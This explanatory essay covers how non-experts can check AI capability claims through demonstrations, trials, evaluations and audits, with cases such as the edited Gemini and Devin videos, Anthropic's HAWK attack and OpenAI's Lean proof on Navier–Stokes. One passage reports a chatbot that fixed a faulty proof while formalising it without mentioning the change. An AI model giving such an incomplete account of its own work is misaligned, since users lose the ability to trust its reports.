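# How non-experts can verify claims about what AI systems can do: demonstrations, evaluations and audits

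## What capability claims say and why outsiders struggle to check them

A capability claim is a statement about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can or cannot do, made to someone who has to act on it. For example, a software vendor might make one to a hospital manager, a laboratory to a regulator, or a critic to newspaper readers. The listener must then decide whether to buy, license or publish, and can rarely look inside the system first. People check such claims mainly through vendor demonstrations, hands-on trials, published evaluations and independent audits. Which of these helps depends on exactly what the speaker claimed, and many claims are vaguer than they look.

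### Models, products and versions

A model is the trained core of an AI system. It is a very large set of numbers that engineers have adjusted, using example data, until it turns an input (such as a letter) into a useful output (such as a draft reply). Most buyers use a model only as part of a system, or product, to which a company has added written instructions, documents to consult, filters, a screen to type into and perhaps a rule that a person signs off the result. Each of these can raise or lower performance, so a good score for the model doesn't guarantee that the product will perform as well.

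The company selling an AI product may not have made the model inside it. Workado, an Arizona firm, sold subscriptions to a tool for detecting AI-written text. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged in a complaint that Workado did not create, train or fine-tune (further adjust) the model the tool used.

Developers often replace their models, and a vendor can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name or price. A test result is evidence about the version tested, so a buyer needs to know which version produced it and which version will be running after the contract starts.

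### Six kinds of claim

Capability claims come in six kinds, and each needs different evidence.

| Kind of claim | What it asserts | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The system has done the task at least once | "This app has planned a wedding." |
| Rate | The system succeeds on a stated share of a stated set of tasks | "It names the right bird in 90% of the photos in this collection." |
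| Comparison | The system does better than a rival system or than people | "It makes fewer mistakes than a human typist." |
| Fitness | The system will work on this user's own tasks, in this user's setting | "It will cope with your accent, in your kitchen." |
| Absence | The system cannot do a certain thing | "The talking toy can't swear." |
| Process | The developer built, tested or safeguarded the system in the way described | "Doctors checked every answer we trained it on." |

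The same advertisement can make a rate claim to one reader and a fitness claim to another. Workado advertised its detector as 98 percent accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT. That is worded as a rate claim, but the firm sold mainly to advertisers, marketers, students and other writers, and a marketer would naturally read it as a fitness claim that the detector would be right about their own copy 98 times in 100. In the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), which explains the settlement of the case, the agency alleged that the model was trained to classify only academic writing. It also alleged that the model was right about 53 percent of the time on non-academic text written by AI, which is close to guessing when there are two choices. Workado settled, so these remain allegations. The meaning of a rate claim can depend heavily on its "stated set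 of tasks", which advertisements tend to omit.

Some sellers make several kinds of claim at once. IntelliVision, whose facial-recognition software is used in home security systems, said the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market (comparison), could not be fooled by a photo or video (absence), and had been trained on millions of faces (process). In a case that IntelliVision also settled, the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for its anti-spoofing claim, that its accuracy claim was false or misleading, and that the training images showed roughly 100,000 people, plus computer-made variants of the same images.

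Even an accurate score can lead readers to unwarranted claims about what a model is fit to do. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel (2025) gives the example of a model launch at which the AI company Anthropic reported a score of 87% for "graduate-level reasoning". The score came from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One reader will conclude that the model can write a research paper, another that it can help with school homework. The first is a much larger fitness claim than the second, but both readers are relying on the same test.

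### The 95% letter-writer

Suppose a vendor offers a city benefits office a tool that drafts replies to residents' letters. Residents write about late payments, a new baby, a rent increase or a form they don't understand. A caseworker sends, edits or discards each draft. The vendor says 95% of the drafts are acceptable.

This claim gives a rate but leaves out which letters the vendor used, who judged the drafts, and whether "acceptable" meant ready to send or fine after ten minutes of editing. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from the university's institute for human-centred AI, recommends asking exactly what the speaker is claiming, what the speaker tested, and whether the two match. The guide also separates things a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from abstractions such as intelligence. "Acceptable" is closer to an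 opinion until someone writes down a rule for it, even though it looks measurable.

The sentence also implies that the tool has produced at least one acceptable draft, which is almost certainly true and hardly worth checking.

The office manager, though, is likely to hear a fitness claim, that 95% of drafts will be acceptable in this office, with this city's rules and these residents' letters. The vendor has not promised that. If the vendor tested the tool on tidy typed enquiries and the office receives handwritten pages about three problems at once, the manager may learn very little from the figure.

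The sentence includes no comparison, but readers can easily supply one because 95 sounds high. Whether it is high depends on how often a supervisor would pass the caseworkers' own first drafts, and the office may never have counted.

The vendor also makes no absence claim, which may be the kind the office needs most. If the office answers 1,000 letters a week, a 5% failure rate means 50 unacceptable drafts. Those drafts could be clumsy, or they could tell people that they have lost money they are entitled to. The manager would like assurance that the tool cannot make the second kind of error, but a 95% success rate does not imply that.

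Finally, any percentage suggests a process claim, that somebody ran an orderly test and got this result. The office can ask for the test. If the vendor can't describe one, the 95% is unsupported.

### Why buyers can't simply look

The economist George Akerlof, in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), worked out what can happen to a market when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad one. Suppose the quality of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so every car has to sell at the same price. At a price of 1, only the owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't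 pay 1 for it. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better remaining cars then won't sell. At any price *p* up to 2, the average car on offer has a quality of *p*/2 and is worth ¾*p* to a buyer. Above 2, every car is for sale, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. The price is always more than the average car on offer is worth to buyers, so no cars are sold.

Akerlof counted honest sellers' loss of their market among the costs of dishonesty, along with the money that cheated buyers lose. The FTC official Chris Mufarrige made a similar complaint about Workado, saying that misleading claims about AI make it harder for legitimate providers to reach consumers.

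Akerlof's car owners know the quality of what they are selling, but a vendor that builds on someone else's AI model may not, which makes the problem worse. The letter-drafting company might have scored a few dozen replies, got 95%, and sincerely believed that figure. Honesty alone would not help the benefits office then, because neither side would know the tool's true accuracy.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a small market of this kind to study how people behave in it. Their 330 online participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews over 30 rounds. In each round they could decide alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were lemons, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw accuracy labels,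 but a third of the lemons were labelled as highly accurate, much as a weak product can score well on a test.

Participants who saw only names used the AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and they learned slowly. The accuracy labels helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, but the benefit shrank once nine in ten systems were lemons. This is partly because seven of the eight systems with a high label are good when the pool of ten contains three lemons, but only one of four is good when it contains nine. A label's value therefore depends on the share of lemons in the market, which real buyers seldom know.

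The experiment is artificial, because few products on sale are wrong 85% of the time on yes-or-no questions and the stakes were only ten cents a decision. But the screen told participants after every round whether the decision had been right, which made their task easier in that respect than a benefits office's would be.

Economists classify goods by that kind of feedback. In *Advertising as Information* (1974), Phillip Nelson restated a distinction he had drawn four years earlier between search qualities, which a buyer can judge before paying, and experience qualities, which the buyer discovers only in use. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of a brand of tinned tuna is an experience quality. Exaggerating a search quality gains a seller little, because customers can check it before they buy. With experience qualities, the customer's main recourse is to not buy again.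 Nelson thought this was enough to keep advertisers honest about what a product is for, so buyers can trust that Pepto-Bismol is a stomach remedy. The claim that it is the most soothing one is empty, because its makers would have reason to say so even if it were the least soothing. By the same reasoning, the benefits office can believe that the tool drafts letters. The "95% acceptable" claim is closer to "most soothing", and a city that signs a contract for several years rarely gets the chance to not buy again.

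Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the category of credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after buying them. Car repair is the standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, explain that the driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. They mention a US Department of Transportation survey which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. They also repeat the folk advice to ask the mechanic for the old part, which works because it gives the customer something to inspect.

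An AI tool doesn't fall into any one of these categories. Where it falls depends on the claim:

- An existence claim is close to a search quality. The buyer can watch the tool do the task before paying.
- A rate claim is an experience quality if the buyer keeps count and can recognise a success. It becomes a search quality if the vendor hands over the test letters and the drafts beforehand.
- A comparison claim is an experience quality at double the price, because someone has to run the rival tool, or the staff, on the same work.
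- A fitness claim looks like the plainest experience quality of all, and for tone and speed it is. For correctness it can shade into credence. A draft that misstates a rule may read beautifully, the busy caseworker sends it, and the resident never finds out.
- An absence claim is mostly a credence quality. A year without a disaster is what the office would see if the tool were safe, and also what it would see if the wrong sort of letter hadn't arrived yet.
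- A process claim is a credence quality almost by definition. No amount of standing in front of a door camera would have told IntelliVision's customers how many faces were in the training data.

### Trust that matches trustworthiness

Since outsiders mostly can't inspect a system, they need indirect evidence about it. In a demonstration, a presenter shows the system performing tasks that the presenter has chosen. In a hands-on trial, prospective users try the system on tasks they choose. An evaluation is a test with fixed tasks, fixed conditions and a scoring rule. In an audit, an independent party with access to non-public information examines the system or its maker against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. None of these is automatically good evidence. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, complain that benchmarks (standard sets of test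 tasks), internal demos and short tests reveal little about how AI systems perform in the real world.

The purpose of checking claims about AI is to help people match their trust to trustworthiness, which includes refusing trust to those who haven't earned it. Trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed, as the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009). Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff and lost billions, while some parents mistrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed children to measles. More trust would have made the first mistake worse, and more suspicion would have made the second worse. In a TEDx talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill argued that the aim of having more trust is misconceived.

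Other people's trust is poor evidence here. When an advertiser says that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong, O'Neill answers that they "jolly well can", and the same applies to a vendor's list of other cities that have bought the letter tool. O'Neill also thinks that people seldom need to judge a whole class of institutions, and more often need to judge a particular claim or commitment. The benefits office needs to know whether the 95% figure for drafts holds for its own letters and the version it will actually get, which is a narrower question than the pollsters' "Can we trust AI?"

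O'Neill also argues that non-experts must be able to use the results of any system of checks. Her example is the medical consent form, which is so long and technical that patients sign it without understanding it. The benefits office could likewise be unable to use a 200-page test report, even if the testing was sound.

Clear evidence doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In one group of the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants could see which systems were good. They avoided the bad ones, but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right nine times in ten, and earned around 20% less than they would have by delegating everything. A benefits office can make the same mistake by turning down a letter tool that works.

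## Vendor demonstrations and what they prove

A vendor that wants a city benefits office to buy its letter-drafting tool will probably start by showing the tool at work. The presenter pastes in a letter from a resident who has missed a payment, and half a minute later a polite, accurate reply appears. "It worked when they showed me," the office manager thinks, "so it works." That conclusion rests on five premises:

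1. The tool wrote the reply that the audience saw.
2. It had no help that the office won't have.
3. It would usually do as well on that letter, so the audience didn't just see a lucky attempt.
4. The office's own letters are like the one in the demonstration.
5. The office will get the same version of the tool.

If all five are true, the manager has good grounds for a fitness claim, that the tool will work in this office. But a genuine demonstration shows only that the tool wrote the reply. This supports an existence claim: the tool has drafted a good letter at least once. The other premises may be true as well, but they depend on things that the presenter controls and the audience mostly can't see:

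- The task. The presenter can choose a letter about a late payment because the tool handles those well, and avoid the handwritten ones about three problems at once.
- The operator. Someone who has used the tool for a year knows how to word a request so that it succeeds.
- The number of takes. A recording may show the first attempt or the fortieth.
- The editing. Cuts can remove a long wait, a wrong answer or a correction.
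- The version. The presenter may be running a larger and more expensive model than the one in the contract.
- Hidden human help. A colleague may have typed in hints beforehand or tidied the draft.

A presenter can use most of these without lying, since everyone expects a salesperson to show the product at its best.

### The arithmetic of retakes

Suppose the tool succeeds on any one attempt with probability *p*, and the presenter films *k* attempts. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one good take is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If the presenter films ten attempts with a tool that succeeds only one time in five, the chance of getting a good video is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

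| Success rate per attempt | 1 take | 5 takes | 10 takes | 50 takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A good demonstration video is weaker evidence when the presenter can choose the best of several attempts. Suppose a strong tool succeeds 95% of the time and a weak one succeeds 20% of the time. If the presenter makes one attempt and shows it whatever happens, a good result is 4.75 times as likely with the strong tool, so it is useful evidence. If the presenter films ten attempts and shows the best, the strong tool is almost certain to produce a good video, but the weak one also has an 89% chance. A good result is then only about 1.1 times as likely with the strong tool, so the video should hardly change the buyer's mind.

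Editing makes the problem worse. Suppose a video has five scenes and the tool must succeed in each. The weak tool would get through all five in one unbroken take about once in 3,000 tries. If the presenter films each scene ten times and joins the best takes, the chance of a flawless video rises to about 57%.

The formula assumes that each attempt is independent. Some tools always succeed on certain letters and always fail on others, so filming the same letter again gives the same result. But the presenter can still try ten different letters and show the one that worked. The formula then still applies, with *p* as the share of letters the tool can handle. Companies can choose which test scores to show in the same way.

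### The Gemini and Devin videos

In December 2023 Google launched a family of AI models called Gemini with a video in which the model seemed to watch a person's hands, listen and respond immediately. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Google staff had given the model typed prompts and still images from the footage. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* (2023) adds that Google dubbed in the spoken part of the conversation.

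The staff had also given the model hints that viewers didn't see. In the video, the presenter squeezes a rubber duck and remarks on the squeak, and Gemini works out what the duck is made of. The staff had shown the model a picture of the duck and typed in that it squeaked when squeezed. Gemini also appeared to follow a ball hidden under one of three shuffled cups, but the staff had told it where the ball started and shown it images representing the swaps. Gemini seemed to invent a guessing game from a world map, but the staff had typed in the rules, with examples of a right and a wrong answer.

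Google's defence was that it had hidden nothing. In a note under the video, it said that it had reduced delays and shortened the model's answers, and in a blog post published at the same time, it explained how staff had made the video. Robison (2023) reported in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* that Hsiao, the executive in charge of Google's chatbot, called the video "completely real" because all the prompts and responses were real. Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, said that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like" and was meant to inspire developers.

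This defence is partly right. Gemini did identify the duck and produce clues about countries, so the video is evidence that it could do these things at least once when given still pictures and typed hints. Most viewers would have concluded that Gemini could hold a conversation about live video, and the footage was no evidence for that. Hsiao's account is also hard to reconcile with the map game, where viewers heard a different request from the one the staff had typed. Vinyals was describing a product that someone might build later, and it is odd to present that as a "hands-on" with an existing model.

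Three months later the start-up Cognition released Devin, a coding agent (an AI system that does programming work over many steps with little supervision). *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) described it as a tireless, skilled teammate. The company also said that Devin had completed real jobs on Upwork, a website where customers hire freelancers (quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*). A launch video showed Devin working on one of these jobs.

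Carl Brown, a software developer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the customer's advertisement. The customer had asked for instructions on setting up some existing software, but Devin wrote code instead. The video showed Devin fixing errors in files that were not in the original software, so Devin had probably created both the files and the errors. The software's documentation already contained the instructions the customer needed. 80 Level's *First AI Software Engineer Creators Are Accused of Lying* brought the accusation to a wider audience.

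If Brown is right, Devin completed a task other than the one the customer had advertised. That would be a more serious problem than retakes, because the video wouldn't show that Devin could do even one real job. Cognition had other evidence, including a record score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming problems, but such a score supports a different claim.

By 2025 Devin was on sale for around $500 a month, so people outside the company could try it. ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations* reported that third-party researchers could not replicate the results in the demonstration, and that AI researchers who assessed the product found it lacking. Later versions would need to be tested separately, since these findings cover only Devin as it was then.

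Viewers of either video could have protected themselves by writing down exactly what the system was supposed to have done and what it was given to work with. "Gemini followed a ball in a live video" and "Gemini followed a ball after someone typed in where it was" are both existence claims, but a buyer would pay much more for a system that could do the first.

### Why demonstrations are still worth asking for

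A demonstration takes the buyer about an hour and can quickly reveal that a product doesn't exist. *Detecting AI Vaporware* (Beaudoin and Krause, 2025), a guide for buyers from a training centre at the California Institute of Technology, calls a demonstration the first tangible step after the slides and white papers, and advises buyers to ask for one as early as possible. It counts it as a major red flag if the vendor can show only a mock-up of the screens with nothing working behind them, because the company is probably looking for customers before it has a product.

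A failed demonstration is more informative than a successful one. Almost any vendor with a working product can show it doing something well, so viewers learn little from a success. A vendor that fails even when it chooses the task and the operator very likely doesn't have a working product.

Beaudoin and Krause also recommend a live session over a recording, with the people who built the product in the room. Marketing staff can repeat buzzwords, but questions about how the product works with a customer's other systems can quickly expose a hastily built demonstration. The buyer might also ask which company's model the product relies on and what happens when that company retires the model.

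Letting the audience choose the tasks helps even more, because it removes the presenter's two main advantages, choosing the tasks and retrying failures. Suppose the benefits office manager picks five letters at random from last month's post, blacks out the names and asks the vendor to run each one once in front of her. A tool that succeeds 20% of the time would get all five right about once in 3,000 sessions, while a tool that succeeds 95% of the time would do so in about 77% of them. Five good drafts would therefore almost rule out the weaker tool, but they would not confirm the vendor's figure of 95%, because a tool that succeeds 70% of the time would also get all five right in about one session in six. Telling a 70% tool from a 95% tool takes many more letters, which the caseworkers should test in a trial they run themselves.

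The random choice matters because people asked on the spot for a task tend to think of an easy or familiar one, which a presenter can prepare for. The manager should also type the requests herself, so that the results don't depend on the presenter's skill with wording, and ask for the version named in the contract. Hidden human help is hard to rule out completely in someone else's building, but a colleague in the next room could not easily write a full page of correct text within seconds.

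### Results that anyone can check

Some demonstrations require no trust in the presenter. Finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone given the answer, 89 and 97, can check it on a calculator. The check works no matter who found the numbers or how many wrong guesses came first, whereas a video can mislead if it was retaken until the system succeeded.

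AI companies have begun to publish results of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, 2026, described an attack that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, which was a candidate for a US digital signature standard. Digital signatures let a web browser confirm that it has reached the right site, and HAWK's designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers. The model found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind the scheme, which halved the effective length of HAWK's keys. For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, this reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

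Anthropic released code with the paper. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the code runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that its designers provided as a challenge. Anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key and signs a message of their choice. The full-size versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key length could restore HAWK's strength, but HAWK would lose the efficiency that made it attractive.

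HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, after confirming the attack, The Hacker News (2026) reported. They had more than a day to examine the attack, because Anthropic had sent it to them in June. Their withdrawal is still strong evidence that the attack works, since nobody had more reason to look for a mistake in it or more of the knowledge needed to find one.

On the same day, Anthropic published a second result from the same model that is much harder to check. It concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, which scrambles a message in ten or more rounds. Researchers often study weakened versions, and Claude found an attack on a seven-round version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack still needs around 2⁸⁹ operations, so nobody can run it. According to Anthropic, the model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then took nearly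 a month to become confident that it was correct. Green thought it unclear how real the speed-up was, because the calculation exists only on paper. A non-expert can safely give the HAWK result more weight than the AES result without understanding the mathematics of either.

Running the HAWK code shows that the attack works, but not how hard it was to find or who deserves the credit. Anthropic says that the agents worked mostly on their own, with project-management advice from one researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) gives the designers' side. The cryptographer Daan van Gent, who had already made progress towards an attack with a colleague, believed that only one modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later that week. Léo Ducas, one of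 HAWK's designers, said that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step.

The number of failures is also unclear. Anthropic described its two main attacks as the strongest it had found so far. It also reported practical attacks on weakened versions of two other ciphers, LEA and Serpent, and much smaller gains against three more algorithms. Being one of the best results of a wider search doesn't make the HAWK attack less correct. But checking a rate claim, such as how often Claude succeeds when it is pointed at a cipher, would require a list of all the attempts.

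### What a proof checker confirms

A computer can check a mathematical proof. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI system writes out a theorem and every step of its proof. A small core program accepts a step only if it follows logically from what came before. If the whole file passes without gaps or extra assumptions, the theorem as written in the file is true.

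The best-known example concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow must stay smooth or can speed up without limit in a finite time, which is called a blowup. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a blowup can happen. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another OpenAI model took 17 more hours to write and check the Lean version.

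When reporters first heard the claim, OpenAI had not yet released its proof. The Next Web, a technology news site, noted that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, by contrast, had published Lean files for results on related equations. OpenAI then released its own files. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* observed that readers no longer had to take the company's word for the mathematics. OpenAI's public collection of files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, gives the two commands that rebuild and recheck everything once Lean is installed, and points to a separate tool for an independent check.

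People still have to check that the formal theorem matches the headline. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes this as the crucial check left to humans. If the Lean file had carelessly defined the outside force on the fluid so that the force itself could become infinite, a blowup would be easy to produce and the theorem would be worthless, but Lean would still accept the proof. An expert therefore has to read the definitions, which is far less work than reading the proof.

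Readers can also take a headline to mean more than was proved. OpenAI's theorem is that blowup can occur when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official rules of the prize problem allow such a force, so the result settles the problem as the institute posed it. But a newspaper reader might have pictured a fluid blowing up with no outside force, which nobody had yet proved. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that in November, again with a Lean version, as the mathematician Terence Tao noted on his blog (Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The headline "AI shows that the fluid equations can blow up" would have been fair for either theorem.

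A passing Lean file also doesn't confirm the written paper that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is −1 or more, and asked it to turn the proof into Lean. The proof rewrote the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the original equals 1 and the rewritten version equals −1. The chatbot used the correct factors instead, without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that the file had passed might have believed that the original argument was sound.

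Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between OpenAI's paper and the Lean code. For example, one estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the closest Lean version requires five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't say that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the paper still needs ordinary review.

That review now often comes last. Mathematicians have started to use Lean files to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they have written an explanation others can follow, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science. In November Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was enormous and existed only in Lean, and Tao expected mathematicians to need some time to digest it.

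A Lean file also looks the same whether a person or a machine wrote it. Outsiders can accept the theorem without trusting OpenAI, but the statement that AI agents found the proof is a process claim, and for that they depend largely on the company's account. By that account, the staff steered the agents a good deal. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When the agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution, and later passed the most useful ideas from group to group. The approach owed much to two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who according to Quanta Magazine had built blowups from an infinite series of layers but had not managed to keep the outside force smooth. Two mathematicians produced the November proof with heavy use of AI, and the Lean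 file doesn't show how they and the AI divided the work.

The failures don't appear in the file either. OpenAI set its agents to work on all six unsolved prize problems and a few others, and announced a full solution to one of the six, Navier–Stokes. The agents wrote roughly 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text), about 130 billion of them on that problem. A success rate of one in six would be too harsh, because staff took agents off the other problems before they had finished. But a reader who heard only about Navier–Stokes might think the system can solve any problem it is given.

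Finally, a proof doesn't show how much it cost to produce. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, and the company used a model that the public couldn't buy. A university that hopes for similar results from an ordinary subscription is relying on a claim that the product suits its needs, which the proof doesn't support.

Checking, on the other hand, has become cheap. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that the cost of formal verification has fallen by a factor of about ten thousand, and says he has used AI to generate formal proofs just to check his work for a short blog post. He suggests other uses, such as proving that a set of security policies is consistent or that an automated contract can never cost its owner more than a certain sum. In both cases, someone can state precisely what counts as success. The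 benefits office could use formal proofs to check the part of a letter that calculates a payment from the city's rules. But it has no formal definition of a clear and considerate reply to someone behind on the rent, so its caseworkers will have to read the drafts.

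## Hands-on trials by the people who will use the tool

When caseworkers try a letter-drafting tool on their own post, the vendor doesn't choose the letters or who uses the tool, so the trial can directly support the claim that the tool suits the office's work. Every other kind of evidence comes from somebody else's tasks, and the office has to guess how similar those tasks are to its own.

Trials vary in how carefully they are planned. In a casual trial, the vendor gives the office a month's free access, staff paste in letters when they have a moment, and the manager asks them at the end what they thought. In a designed trial, the office decides beforehand which letters to use, what counts as success and who will judge. Casual use is a good way to find out whether the tool is awkward, fails on scanned pages or writes in a tone that residents would hate, but it is a poor way to find out how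 often the tool is right.

### Generalising from a few answers

Nobody can try every letter, so a caseworker who has seen the tool handle a few will guess how it handles the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied such guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model (the type of model behind chatbots) was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks that included law, literature, mathematics and reasoning puzzles.

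When the researchers paired questions at random, people mostly kept their estimates the same, which is sensible, since a right answer about a television sitcom says little about arithmetic. Questions that looked related misled them. People who saw a correct answer to a problem about household income and saving became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B, one of the models tested, solved that problem and got the basic arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one question about a football match but lost track in another with almost the same wording, although a person who got one right would nearly always get the other right.

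A more capable model can serve its users worse. Suppose one model can do arithmetic but no other mathematics, while a second can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Users of the first model soon see its limits, ask it only arithmetic questions and always get the right answer. Users of the second conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they divide their questions equally among arithmetic, basic calculus and advanced calculus, a third of the answers they get are wrong.

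Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models, using a small model trained on the survey to predict what people would believe. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, did best when the simulated users relied on any answer they thought more than 50% likely to be right. It did worst when they required 99% confidence and wrong answers were penalized correspondingly more. The gap was small (0.379 against 0.392 for the top model, on a scale from 0 to 1) and the beliefs were simulated, so this is weaker evidence than the survey. The models are also long out of date, and current ones make far fewer mistakes of this sort.

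People's expectations may change more slowly than the models do. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reported that people expect an AI system that is good at one kind of task to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that tasks that are hard for humans would also be hard for a model. A caseworker who watches the tool resolve a difficult overpayment may therefore stop checking its replies about changes of address, although its success with the overpayment is little evidence that those replies are correct.

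### Judging a draft by how it reads

A trial also depends on the user recognising a bad draft, which can be hard because language models write fluently even when they are wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was correct. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, both with long explanations, participants would rate the right one higher about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 57% when the answers came with no explanation, only a phrase such as "I am sure".

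In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI assistant. Adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. (Agreement with wrong answers was high because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.) Adding links to sources, with no explanation, cut agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%, although participants opened a link only about 28% of the time. People also agreed less often with a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself.

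The evidence on length alone is mixed. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that people caught 25% of errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones, but it had only 24 participants. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no link between the length of answers and how much they persuaded people, but the longer answers were also more personalised, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of length. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants rated genuine answers as more accurate than made-up ones. A caseworker will probably catch some bad drafts by reading them, but the office can't assume that she will catch most.

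More practice with a tool doesn't necessarily help people judge it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people answered 30 tricky questions and then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow a reliable assistant far more often than an unreliable one (67% of the time against 21%). Participants who got no such feedback followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. An ordinary drafting tool isn't instructed to mislead, so these percentages won't carry over to the benefits office. But the caseworkers there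 would also get little feedback, since they seldom learn that a draft they sent was wrong.

### Feeling faster

Vendors often promise to save time too, and users may expect to notice whether a tool does. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this with 16 experienced programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Each programmer listed real jobs to do on a software project they knew well, and predicted how long each job would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each job, whether the programmer could use AI. Listing the jobs first prevented programmers from saving the easy ones for the AI. The programmers completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average.

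The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the jobs took 19% longer when they could use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. The programmers were reasonably good at predicting which jobs would be long, but they misjudged what the AI added. Screen recordings showed that, with AI available, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing requests, waiting for output and checking it.

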